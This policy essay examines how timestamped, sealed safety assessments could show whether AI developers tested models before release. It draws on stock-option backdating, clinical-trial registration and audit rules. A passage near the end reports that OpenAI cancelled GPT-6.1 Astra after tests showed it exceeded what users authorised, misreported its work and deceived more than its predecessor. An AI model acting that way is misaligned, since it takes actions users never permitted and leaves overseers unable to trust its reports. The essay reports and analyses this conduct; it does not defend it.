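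Lawyers who advise companies are less sure that the review will stay voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asks whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates". Skadden, another law firm, thinks in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. TechTarget (2026) says that companies that want federal contracts may find it hard to refuse the review.

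Anthropic's experience helps explain the worry. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That dispute was not about safety testing, but it showed other developers that the government can penalize a company for refusing, even without a licensing law. Section 3(c) also only limits how to read this one section, so Congress or a later order could still create a licence.

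The order does not create a licence, although a company with a lot of government business might reasonably treat the review as compulsory. Neither side of the dispute has stressed that a licence would give the public better evidence. A licence is normally a dated document that names a product, so anyone could compare its date with the release date. A voluntary review with secret rules and results puts some of the same pressure on the developer but gives outsiders nothing to check.

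### What a tester should publish

A tester can confirm the essential facts without revealing its questions, its results or the developer's secrets. In the March 2027 example, the outside laboratory would need to publish only four things:

| Item | Example | What outsiders can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The snapshot's exact name, and the hash of its weights as supplied by the developer | Whether the developer released the version that the laboratory tested |
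| Access dates | 1 to 19 February 2027, with safeguards on and off | Whether access came before the release, and how long it lasted |
| Scope | Hacking only | Which parts of the assessment nobody outside has confirmed |
| Date of the findings | Sent to the developer on 22 February | Whether decision-makers could have read them by 26 February |

The laboratory should state the scope of its testing as carefully as the dates. Otherwise readers may assume that it examined everything, and a developer may be content not to correct them. The laboratory should also state that it is not certifying the model as safe. If it ran out of time, as Apollo did, it should put "no findings" in the last row.

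A developer may not want competitors to learn about an unreleased model, so the laboratory can wait until release day to publish its statement. The two sides should agree on this in the access contract, before testing starts, and the developer should have no right to veto the statement afterwards. Otherwise a company that disliked the findings could keep the test secret.

The laboratory can also timestamp its full, confidential report on 22 February and include the report's hash in the statement, in case the developer later disputes what the laboratory told it.

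Government testers could do the same. CAISI could publish these four items for each of its evaluations after the model is released, without including scores or classified information. Even the scope of the NSA's reviews would be simple to state, since the order limits them to cyber abilities.

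## What dated records changed in finance, medicine and auditing

Timestamps, deposits and outside testers can show when a developer assessed a model, but not whether developers would behave differently if they had to prove the date. No large AI developer is known to seal its assessments, so evidence about behavior has to come from fields where regulators and journals have required dated records for years. The clearest results come from a 2002 US rule on executives' stock options.

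### How executives backdated stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a board decides on 30 June, when the shares are at $25, to grant an executive options on 100,000 shares. If the company dates the paperwork 4 June, when the shares were at $20, the executive can buy them for $500,000 less. The company could have openly set the price at $20, but under accounting rules it would then have had to record the discount as an expense, and shareholders tend to object to discounts for executives.

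In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, Lie (2004) examined 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. He measured abnormal returns, meaning a share's actual return minus the return a standard model predicts from market movements. For grants that did not fall at the same time every year, the abnormal return averaged about −3% over the 30 trading days before the grant, about +2% over the next 10 days, and almost another 2% over the 20 days after that.

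Lie also found that the part of the return driven by the whole market was unusually low before the grants and unusually high afterwards. This suggests backdating, although executives could also have produced the overall pattern by granting options just before good news came out. An executive may know next quarter's profits but is unlikely to know where the market will go next week, and backdating doesn't require predicting it. Lie conceded that some insiders might be able to forecast the market, and that his averages could not identify which companies had backdated.

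*Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) cites an earlier case of alleged backdating, a June 2003 complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, against the software company Peregrine Systems. The SEC alleged that Peregrine's option administrator looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. According to the complaint, Peregrine understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result.

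### The two-day rule

Slow reporting made it easy to backdate stock option grants. Executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the SEC. In one sample of grants from 1992 to 2002, the average delay was 170 days. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report each grant within two business days, and the SEC made the report public a day later. A company that met the deadline could backdate a grant by at most two business days.

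Heron and Lie compared grants at large companies before and after the rule. They then grouped all grants made after the rule, including those at smaller companies, by how long the executive took to file. The table gives average abnormal returns for unscheduled grants to chief executives.

| Grants | Number | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies, before the rule | 1,647 | −5.61% | +3.67% |
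| Large companies, after the rule | 1,578 | −1.03% | +0.99% |
| After the rule, filed within one day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| After the rule, filed on the second day | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| After the rule, filed on the third day | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| After the rule, filed later still | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

At large companies, the average abnormal return on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%. For grants filed within a day, none of the returns differed significantly from zero.

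The rule came soon after Enron and WorldCom collapsed and the dot-com boom ended, so executives may have become more careful simply because investors were watching them more closely. The first two rows of the table are consistent with that explanation. The last four mostly rule it out, because all those grants came after the scandals, yet the pattern vanished for grants filed within a day and was strongest for those filed last. Inside knowledge of good news doesn't explain this difference either, since an executive with such knowledge would profit just as much by filing promptly.

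However, the companies chose when to file. A company that backdates a grant by two weeks will necessarily file late relative to the false date, so late filing is partly a result of backdating. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that backdating produced the pattern, but weaker evidence of how late filers would have behaved if forced to file on time.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was, using 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies. Without manipulation, about half of all grants should have a lower return in the 20 trading days after the grant than in the 20 days before. Suppose companies manipulate a fraction p of grants, and that a higher return always follows these. The fraction q with a lower return is then half of the rest:

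q = (1 − p) / 2, so p = 1 − 2q.

Among unscheduled grants priced at the market price, Heron and Lie estimated p at 23.0% before the rule (q = 38.5%) and 10.0% after it. After the rule, p was 7.0% for grants filed on time and 19.9% for those filed late, which is close to the rate before the rule. The method also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news, but these seem to have been rare because the estimate for grants filed within a day was only 0.3%.

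The rule therefore cut manipulation by roughly half, and companies that met the deadline had less to gain from manipulating grant dates. Compliance improved slowly, with executives filing 66% of grants on time in the last months of 2002 and 87% in 2005. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation over their option grants, but most of this followed newspaper reports in 2006, after the last grants in the study. The SEC had opened a few cases before then, so fear of being caught may have contributed to the drop in manipulation, but the short deadline probably caused most of it.

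### Registering clinical trials

Medical researchers can also use hindsight. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a fluke result. The chance of at least one fluke is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can present the fluke as the outcome they had planned to test. To prevent this, they are supposed to register the trial in a public database before enrolling the first patient and name the primary outcome they will use to judge the treatment. The largest US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals, through the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), made advance registration a condition of publication for trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005.

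Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

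The best reason to think that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free and willing to choose their primary outcome at the end, about half of the 25 could have reported a success, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

Even so, this before-and-after comparison covers a small number of trials, and Kaplan and Irvin say it cannot show cause. Registration began at the same time for every trial in the sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals were also tightening their reporting standards.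 Kaplan and Irvin did find that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), which is evidence against the explanation that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives.

Differences in what the trials measured can't explain much of the drop. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged success by measures such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, compared with four of the 25 later ones. It is usually easier to lower blood pressure than to prevent deaths, but seven of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events still found a benefit.

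The timing of registration is a bigger problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if researchers had registered it before publication, which can be years after the first patient enrolled. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them probably enrolled patients before it existed. Registration may still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the last moment, but for trials registered after enrollment began, the entry was not a dated record of the original plan.

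Research on another treatment, acupuncture, doesn't show the same effect. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* covers 169 trials with a stated primary outcome. Of those registered in advance, 57.8% reported a significant result, compared with 51.4% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers who ran the trials chose whether to register them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Registration probably contributed to the drop in the heart trials, but how much is unknown.

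### Late registration and changed outcomes

A registry can prevent hindsight only if researchers register on time, and many still don't. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found advance registration in 3% of trials in 2009 and 21% in 2013. More recent studies found rates of 58.6% among rheumatology trials and 69% among Swiss trials. Of the trials that *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, received between 2019 and 2021, those registered late were typically registered about six months after enrolling their first patient.

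Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, followed 11,908 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 cases (2.0%), researchers registered the trial after its stated start date and then changed the start date to a later one, which made the registration appear timely. In two-thirds of these cases, they made the change after the trial had ended. None of the papers published for 113 of these trials mentioned the change, and 12 stated that the trial had been registered in advance.

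Some of these changes may have been honest corrections, and Holst and Carlisle have no evidence of intent. They could find the changes only because the registry keeps every earlier version of an entry. Someone who read only the current page would see nothing wrong, and neither would someone who read only the later edition of Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Registering on time doesn't guarantee that researchers report what they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 70 earlier analyses covering 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimates that in 29% to 37% of studies, the primary outcome in the paper differs in some way from the one in the registration or study plan. Many of the analyses didn't separate hidden changes from those the researchers openly explained, which are legitimate, so the range includes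 both.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, accepted any change to a trial's planned outcomes that the researchers had disclosed. They checked all 67 trials that five top medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and found that 58 (87%) had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Most of the problems concerned secondary outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones.

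### What journals and regulators did about it

Journals can refuse to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, which is a powerful sanction because researchers need to publish. Blanco and colleagues traced 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* without proper advance registration. Journals eventually published 155 of them (88%), including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only about one in six of the published papers openly disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* also asks authors whether they registered in advance. Among 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood it, but a journal that relied on their answers would have missed most of the late registrations.

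Publicly pointing out the discrepancies achieved little. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 misreported trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the letters cited.

Peer reviewers could catch these problems before publication, but in a survey described in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only a third of 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial said they had examined its registry entry. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, tested sending reviewers a summary of the entry. The summaries did not detectably improve the match between registered and published outcomes, although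 the study was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Assigning one reviewer specifically to compare the paper with its registration looks more promising. When journals did this in the small pilot reported in *Discrepancy review*, authors addressed most of that reviewer's comments.

People who summarise medical evidence can also penalise late or missing registration by leaving a trial out. In *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, reviewers of COVID-19 research marked 51 trials for exclusion, 39 for late registration and 12 for no registration, and approved 109 others. This penalty can affect researchers even after a journal has accepted their work, but only if someone later reviews the same treatment.

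The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine those who break federal rules on registering clinical trials and reporting their results. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA granted a campaign group's request to publish the warnings but refused its request for fines. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that in March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after finding that 29.6% of the studies it had checked lacked required results. Those letters were about missing results, and researchers who only register late have even less reason to expect action from the FDA.

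### Registered Reports

Some journals decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. For these Registered Reports, researchers submit their question and methods, and the journal agrees to publish whatever they find, provided they follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

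Researchers choose the format themselves, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Someone who doubts a famous finding and expects to refute it has good reason to want guaranteed publication, and many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier experiments. The format also both fixes the plan in advance and keeps disappointing results from going unpublished, and the study cannot separate these effects. Still, 96% is too high to reflect psychology accurately, because researchers would have to be right about almost everything they test and run studies large enough to show it.

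### Closing the audit file

Auditors were among those who failed to stop option backdating, even though they are supposed to examine board minutes, which could have exposed false grant dates. Heron and Lie found that each of the five largest audit firms had audited companies that manipulated grants. Auditors also keep their own dated records, under stricter rules than those for clinical trials.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, sets rules for audit records in *AS 1215*. The audit team must finish all necessary work, and its supervisors must review it, before the firm releases its report. The file must show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. It must also include evidence that contradicts the final conclusions. The firm has 14 days after the release to assemble the complete file, which it must keep for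 seven years.

After that deadline, nobody may remove anything. Staff may add documents, but each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. If an audit firm releases its report on 1 March, it has to close the file by 15 March. An auditor who notices on 2 April that a memo is missing can still add it, but must record that it was added on 2 April and explain why. If there is doubt about whether the team did the work, the firm needs persuasive evidence that it did, and under the PCAOB standard a spoken explanation alone is not enough.

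Auditors used to have 45 days to assemble their final documentation. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the board shortened this limit in 2024, partly to leave less time for improper changes. The largest firms had to comply for financial years starting from 15 December 2024, and smaller firms a year later. It is too early to tell whether the shorter limit has reduced tampering, which would be harder to measure than option backdating because audit files are private.

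Enforcement cases show that firms have altered files despite the rules. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for violations that included issuing false audit reports, altering documents and misleading investigators. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million to settle charges that included changing past audit work after it obtained stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. The rules gave regulators a clear violation to punish, but the KPMG case suggests that inspections deter tampering best when firms don't know which files will be inspected.

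### Why dating worked better for options

The two-day rule worked because it left companies little time to cheat, though two days was still enough for some. In their first study, Heron and Lie found signs of backdating among grants filed on the second day, so they recommended a deadline of the same day or the next. In their 2009 study, they estimated that 11.8% of the grants in that group were manipulated. Clinical trials can run for years, so researchers who register six months late may already have seen some of their data.

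The dates were also easy to check. Share prices are public, so two professors with a computer could test thousands of grants at once without the companies' cooperation. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours for each trial, because someone had to read the plan and the paper and decide whether they described the same outcome. Software like Holst and Carlisle's can find altered dates, but it can't judge whether an outcome has changed.

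A registered plan can also be too vague to hold anyone to, unlike a grant date or a share price, which is exact. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* examined 559 published trials and found that 74 (13%) had registered without a clear primary outcome. Even if registered on time, such a plan would not stop researchers from choosing their outcome later.

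The deadline limited how far companies could backdate grants if they filed on time. Penalties mattered more for companies that ignored the deadline, which went on manipulating about one grant in five. Most researchers who register trials late are in a similar position, because the registry shows that they were late but a journal will usually publish the trial anyway.

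## Whether provable dates would change what AI labs do

A developer that is tempted to release a model before finishing its assessment faces much the same choice as a company tempted to backdate stock options. In a simple model, releasing early pays if

G > p × (F + R).

G is what the developer gains from the earlier release, p is the chance that someone finds out, F is the fine, and R is the business it loses because its reputation suffers.

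### When releasing early pays

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, or roughly $95,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of that revenue.

Suppose finishing the tests would delay a launch by ten days, and the new model would raise revenue by 2%. Ten days of revenue is about $1.37 billion, so G is 2% of that, or about $27 million. The table shows how likely detection must be for waiting to be the better choice. The $100 million figure for lost business is a guess.

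| What the developer loses if caught | Amount | Waiting pays if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| That fine plus $100 million in lost business | $101 million | 27% |
| The EU's maximum fine | $1.5 billion | 1.8% |

On these figures, California's fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. Gallagher makes a similar objection by comparing the fine with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The gain from one early launch is a better comparison, because even a very rich company has no reason to break a rule if the fine exceeds what it gains. The EU's maximum fine would far exceed that gain, but a company may reasonably expect to pay far less than the maximum.

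In a close race, G could be much larger. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If launching first were worth ten times as much, or about $270 million, a guaranteed loss of $101 million would no longer deter a lab.

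### What a timestamp changes

Suppose the law required developers to seal the report before release and open it afterwards. A developer that released the model before sealing the report would have no valid timestamp from before the launch, so the chance of detection might rise from 5% to nearly 100%. In the table's middle row, the expected loss would rise from about $5 million to $101 million, and the developer would wait to release the model.

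The timestamp would not change the gain from launching early or the size of the fine. It would affect the company's reputation only if customers, investors or staff cared whether the assessment was finished before the release.

The developer could also seal a thin report on time, launch on the planned day and keep the whole $27 million. A timestamp doesn't make a thin report easier to spot, so if the chance of someone spotting it is 5%, the expected loss is only $5 million. If a regulator closely read one report in five, the expected loss would be about $20 million, which is still less than the gain. Reading one in three would raise it to about $34 million, which would be enough to deter the developer if the readers always recognised a thin report.

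Requiring developers to prove when they completed their assessments could therefore lead some to do superficial assessments before release instead of thorough ones that finish later. That would be worse, because a thorough assessment finished after release can still lead a developer to withdraw the model or add safeguards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards, as they can with aeroplanes. In the simple model, that power reduces G instead of raising the fine, because a developer gains little from launching ten days early if a regulator can make it withdraw the model on the eleventh day.

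### What silence would tell outsiders

Many safety measures are expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that tighter security during training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The article also quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, warning that costly rules could protect large developers from smaller rivals. This objection largely doesn't apply to timestamps, because a start-up can afford them as easily as OpenAI can.

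Since a timestamp costs almost nothing, a developer that finished its assessment on time has little reason not to prove it. Once most developers do so, outsiders can reasonably suspect the rest. Suppose that developers finish the assessment in time for 80 of every 100 releases, and that those who don't finish never seal anything:

| Share of finished assessments that developers seal | Releases without a seal | Share of unsealed releases with a finished assessment |
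|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80% |
| 50% | 60 | 67% |
| 95% | 24 | 17% |

Each developer that proves its assessment date makes developers that haven't look worse, which gives them more reason to prove theirs. Economists call this process unravelling.

No large developer is known to timestamp its safety assessments in a verifiable way, so the lack of a timestamp doesn't yet suggest that a company finished late. The first company to provide timestamps would gain little, because nobody yet suspects the others. A large customer that asked for timestamps in its contracts would probably achieve more than a single company that volunteered them.

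Even if sealing became common, outsiders who treated every silent developer as late would sometimes be wrong, because some developers would have other reasons for silence. A company that finished on time but dislikes the result may prefer to seal nothing if it has to open whatever it seals. Its lawyers may advise against creating another record that a court could demand. It may also be unable to say when the assessment was "finished", because testing continues after release.

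The argument also weakens if developers seal thin reports. If ten of the 20 late developers in the last row sealed an unfinished draft, only 88% of sealed releases would have a finished assessment, barely more than the 80% an outsider would have assumed without any seals. The argument would weaken similarly if developers opened only the favourable reports.

Developers can also date a finding by announcing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said its tests of the unreleased Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Its *Safety overview* (2026) shows that it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the public knew of the finding 27 days before the release. The announcement proved the order at least as clearly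 as a hash could have. Sealing is more useful for findings that a company isn't willing to announce, such as a security weakness it hasn't yet fixed.

### A fixed record for staff and courts

In the March 2027 example, someone changed the report's risk rating from "moderate" to "low" on 24 February. If the safety team had sealed its own version the day before, the new rating would have needed a second entry in the log, and the company would later have had to explain the change. A manager who knows this has less reason to ask for an unjustified edit, and staff have an easy way to refuse.

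This protection depends on who controls the seal. If the safety team seals its report as soon as it finishes, executives can dispute the findings but can't erase them. If executives decide when to seal, they can ask for edits until they are satisfied, and the timestamp makes the edited version look more trustworthy than it is.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, has seen a published record influence decisions there. In May 2025 the company published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later considered loosening a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is one insider's account. It also concerns a public document, and a sealed report might have had no such effect if nobody expected it to be opened.

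A seal would also help an employee who reported a violation. The company could not dismiss a leaked report as a forgery if the report matched a hash the company had logged before launch. But the hash would not help a court obtain a report that the company refused to hand over, the kind of problem California's attorney general says he has had with OpenAI.

Honest developers would benefit too. If a company's statement about a model turned out to be wrong, the company could use its sealed report to show that the evidence had supported the statement at the time, and so claim the good-faith exception in California's law. Without a dated record, it would have to persuade a court that it had not written the justification afterwards.

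### What staff might stop writing down

Staff who expect a prosecutor to read their report may write less frankly. An engineer might write "we found no conclusive evidence of deception" instead of "this model worries me", and lawyers might want to approve every paragraph before the team seals it. The report would then be less useful to decision-makers when they most need candor.

The duty to open every sealed report causes this problem, but it also stops developers from hiding the bad ones. A partial solution is for software to seal the raw test results automatically, while staff discuss them in documents that the duty doesn't cover. Nobody can tone down a log of what a model did, but the documents left out may contain the best evidence of how the company reached its decision.

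Requiring developers to prove that an assessment was complete before release could also discourage slow tests. Anthropic (2026) describes supporting a large laboratory trial because quick tests could no longer show whether its models posed a biological risk. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A developer could delay release until the trial ended, but it would be much cheaper to leave the trial out of the assessment. The developer could then prove that it finished the assessment on time, even though the assessment lacked the most informative test. Regulators could discourage this by asking for a dated plan that lists which results will arrive after release.

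A rule could also delay releases without improving the tests. For example, a regulator might require two weeks between the seal and the launch. Outside testers could use that time well if they had access to the model. Without that access, the delay would cost the developer about $38 million, based on the earlier figures, and nobody would read the report in the meantime.

### Pressure to find nothing

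Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on severe risks, in 2023. In earlier versions, it promised to pause if a model became too capable before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher reports that, according to Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

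A timestamp would not have relieved this pressure, because the pressure affected what staff concluded before there was anything to seal. A timestamp might even have increased it, since a manager who can't change a finding after it is sealed can only change it beforehand.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the pressure had limits. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for some models, and it says it has taken this precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it also says it could add these safeguards at reasonable cost. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold might have meant stopping development, and a company's willingness to pay for filters is weak evidence of whether it would make that declaration.

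*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, also describes a perverse incentive in the old policy. Anthropic removed much of that incentive in February 2026 by dropping the promise to pause. The company explained that its tests gave ambiguous answers, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company could not make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

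The new policy instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk and explains why it went ahead with development and release. Because a bad conclusion no longer forces a pause, the reports may well be more honest, but such a conclusion may also change nothing. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause under the old policy anyway, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

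The new policy gives Anthropic's regular staff access to the unredacted Risk Reports. Executives will find it hard to quietly replace a report that many employees have read, so wide internal access provides some of the protection of a seal.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

If dated records make it easier to prove that developers broke their own rules, developers may write weaker ones. Anthropic already has two sets of rules, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the framework it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law.

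Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company keeps a separate voluntary policy to set out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. This is sensible, because a company that expects to revise its views every few months would not want each experiment to become a legal duty. Gallagher, who criticised the legal framework as thin, adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

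Both explanations can be true, and both suggest that legal force makes companies more careful about what they promise. Provable dates would add to this effect, because a rule that tests must end 14 days before launch is much riskier for a company if anyone can check when the tests ended and when the model launched.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is weaker evidence that enforcement leads to weaker rules, because the promise was in the voluntary policy and the company's stated reasons were unrelated to the risk of lawsuits. In December, Anthropic had praised California's law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped the promise and explained why.

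Regulators could avoid the problem by setting the minimum content of an assessment themselves, so that a developer could not make its dates easier to meet by promising less. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board sets the standards that companies must meet.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. In a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for describing the work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in tests.

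No law required OpenAI to timestamp these tests. Because OpenAI did not release the model, nobody needs a timestamp to check whether the tests came before release. The case is strong evidence that an assessment can change a decision.

The simple model doesn't explain the cancellation, because it leaves out the developer's own interest in not releasing a bad product. If V is the damage to itself that a developer avoids by acting on the tests, releasing early pays only if

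G > p × (F + R) + V.

Even with no chance of detection, the developer will hold the model back if V is larger than G. For GPT-6.1 Astra, G was probably modest because customers already had new models to buy. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. V was probably large because users would soon have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, and California was already investigating OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face.

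The cancellation is therefore less informative about risks that users would not notice. If a model slightly raised the chance that someone could build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on strangers, perhaps years later, and customers might never complain. V would be small compared with the harm to society, so the decision would depend much more on penalties and the chance of detection.

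Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's cancellation of a launch in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Outsiders learn about a cancelled launch when a newspaper reports it or the company confirms it. They rarely hear about a launch that went ahead despite bad assessment results, so one cancellation can't show how often such results stop a release. If developers had to seal every assessment and open it later, outsiders could count how many models with bad results were cancelled and how many were released.

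### Anthropic delays training

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the original start as November. Anthropic had not yet trained the model, so no test of it can have caused the delay, although some reports described it as a delayed release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, which was meant to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety".

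The delay does show that a leading developer will sometimes slow down without a legal duty to do so, even nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security, which is a bigger commitment than a statement. But the company was under heavy pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

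Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may punish a safety delay less than they do in the model, and some may even value it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend.

Amodei's essay contains a better example of an assessment changing a release. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he says Anthropic recently paused the general release of new models because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing.

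In that passage, Amodei doesn't name the models or say when Anthropic tested the filters, so outsiders can't match the account to any particular launch. Anthropic could fix this by sealing a record of the failed test and opening the record when it releases the models. Readers could then compare the failed test with the one the filters eventually passed, and check whether Anthropic lowered the pass mark in between.
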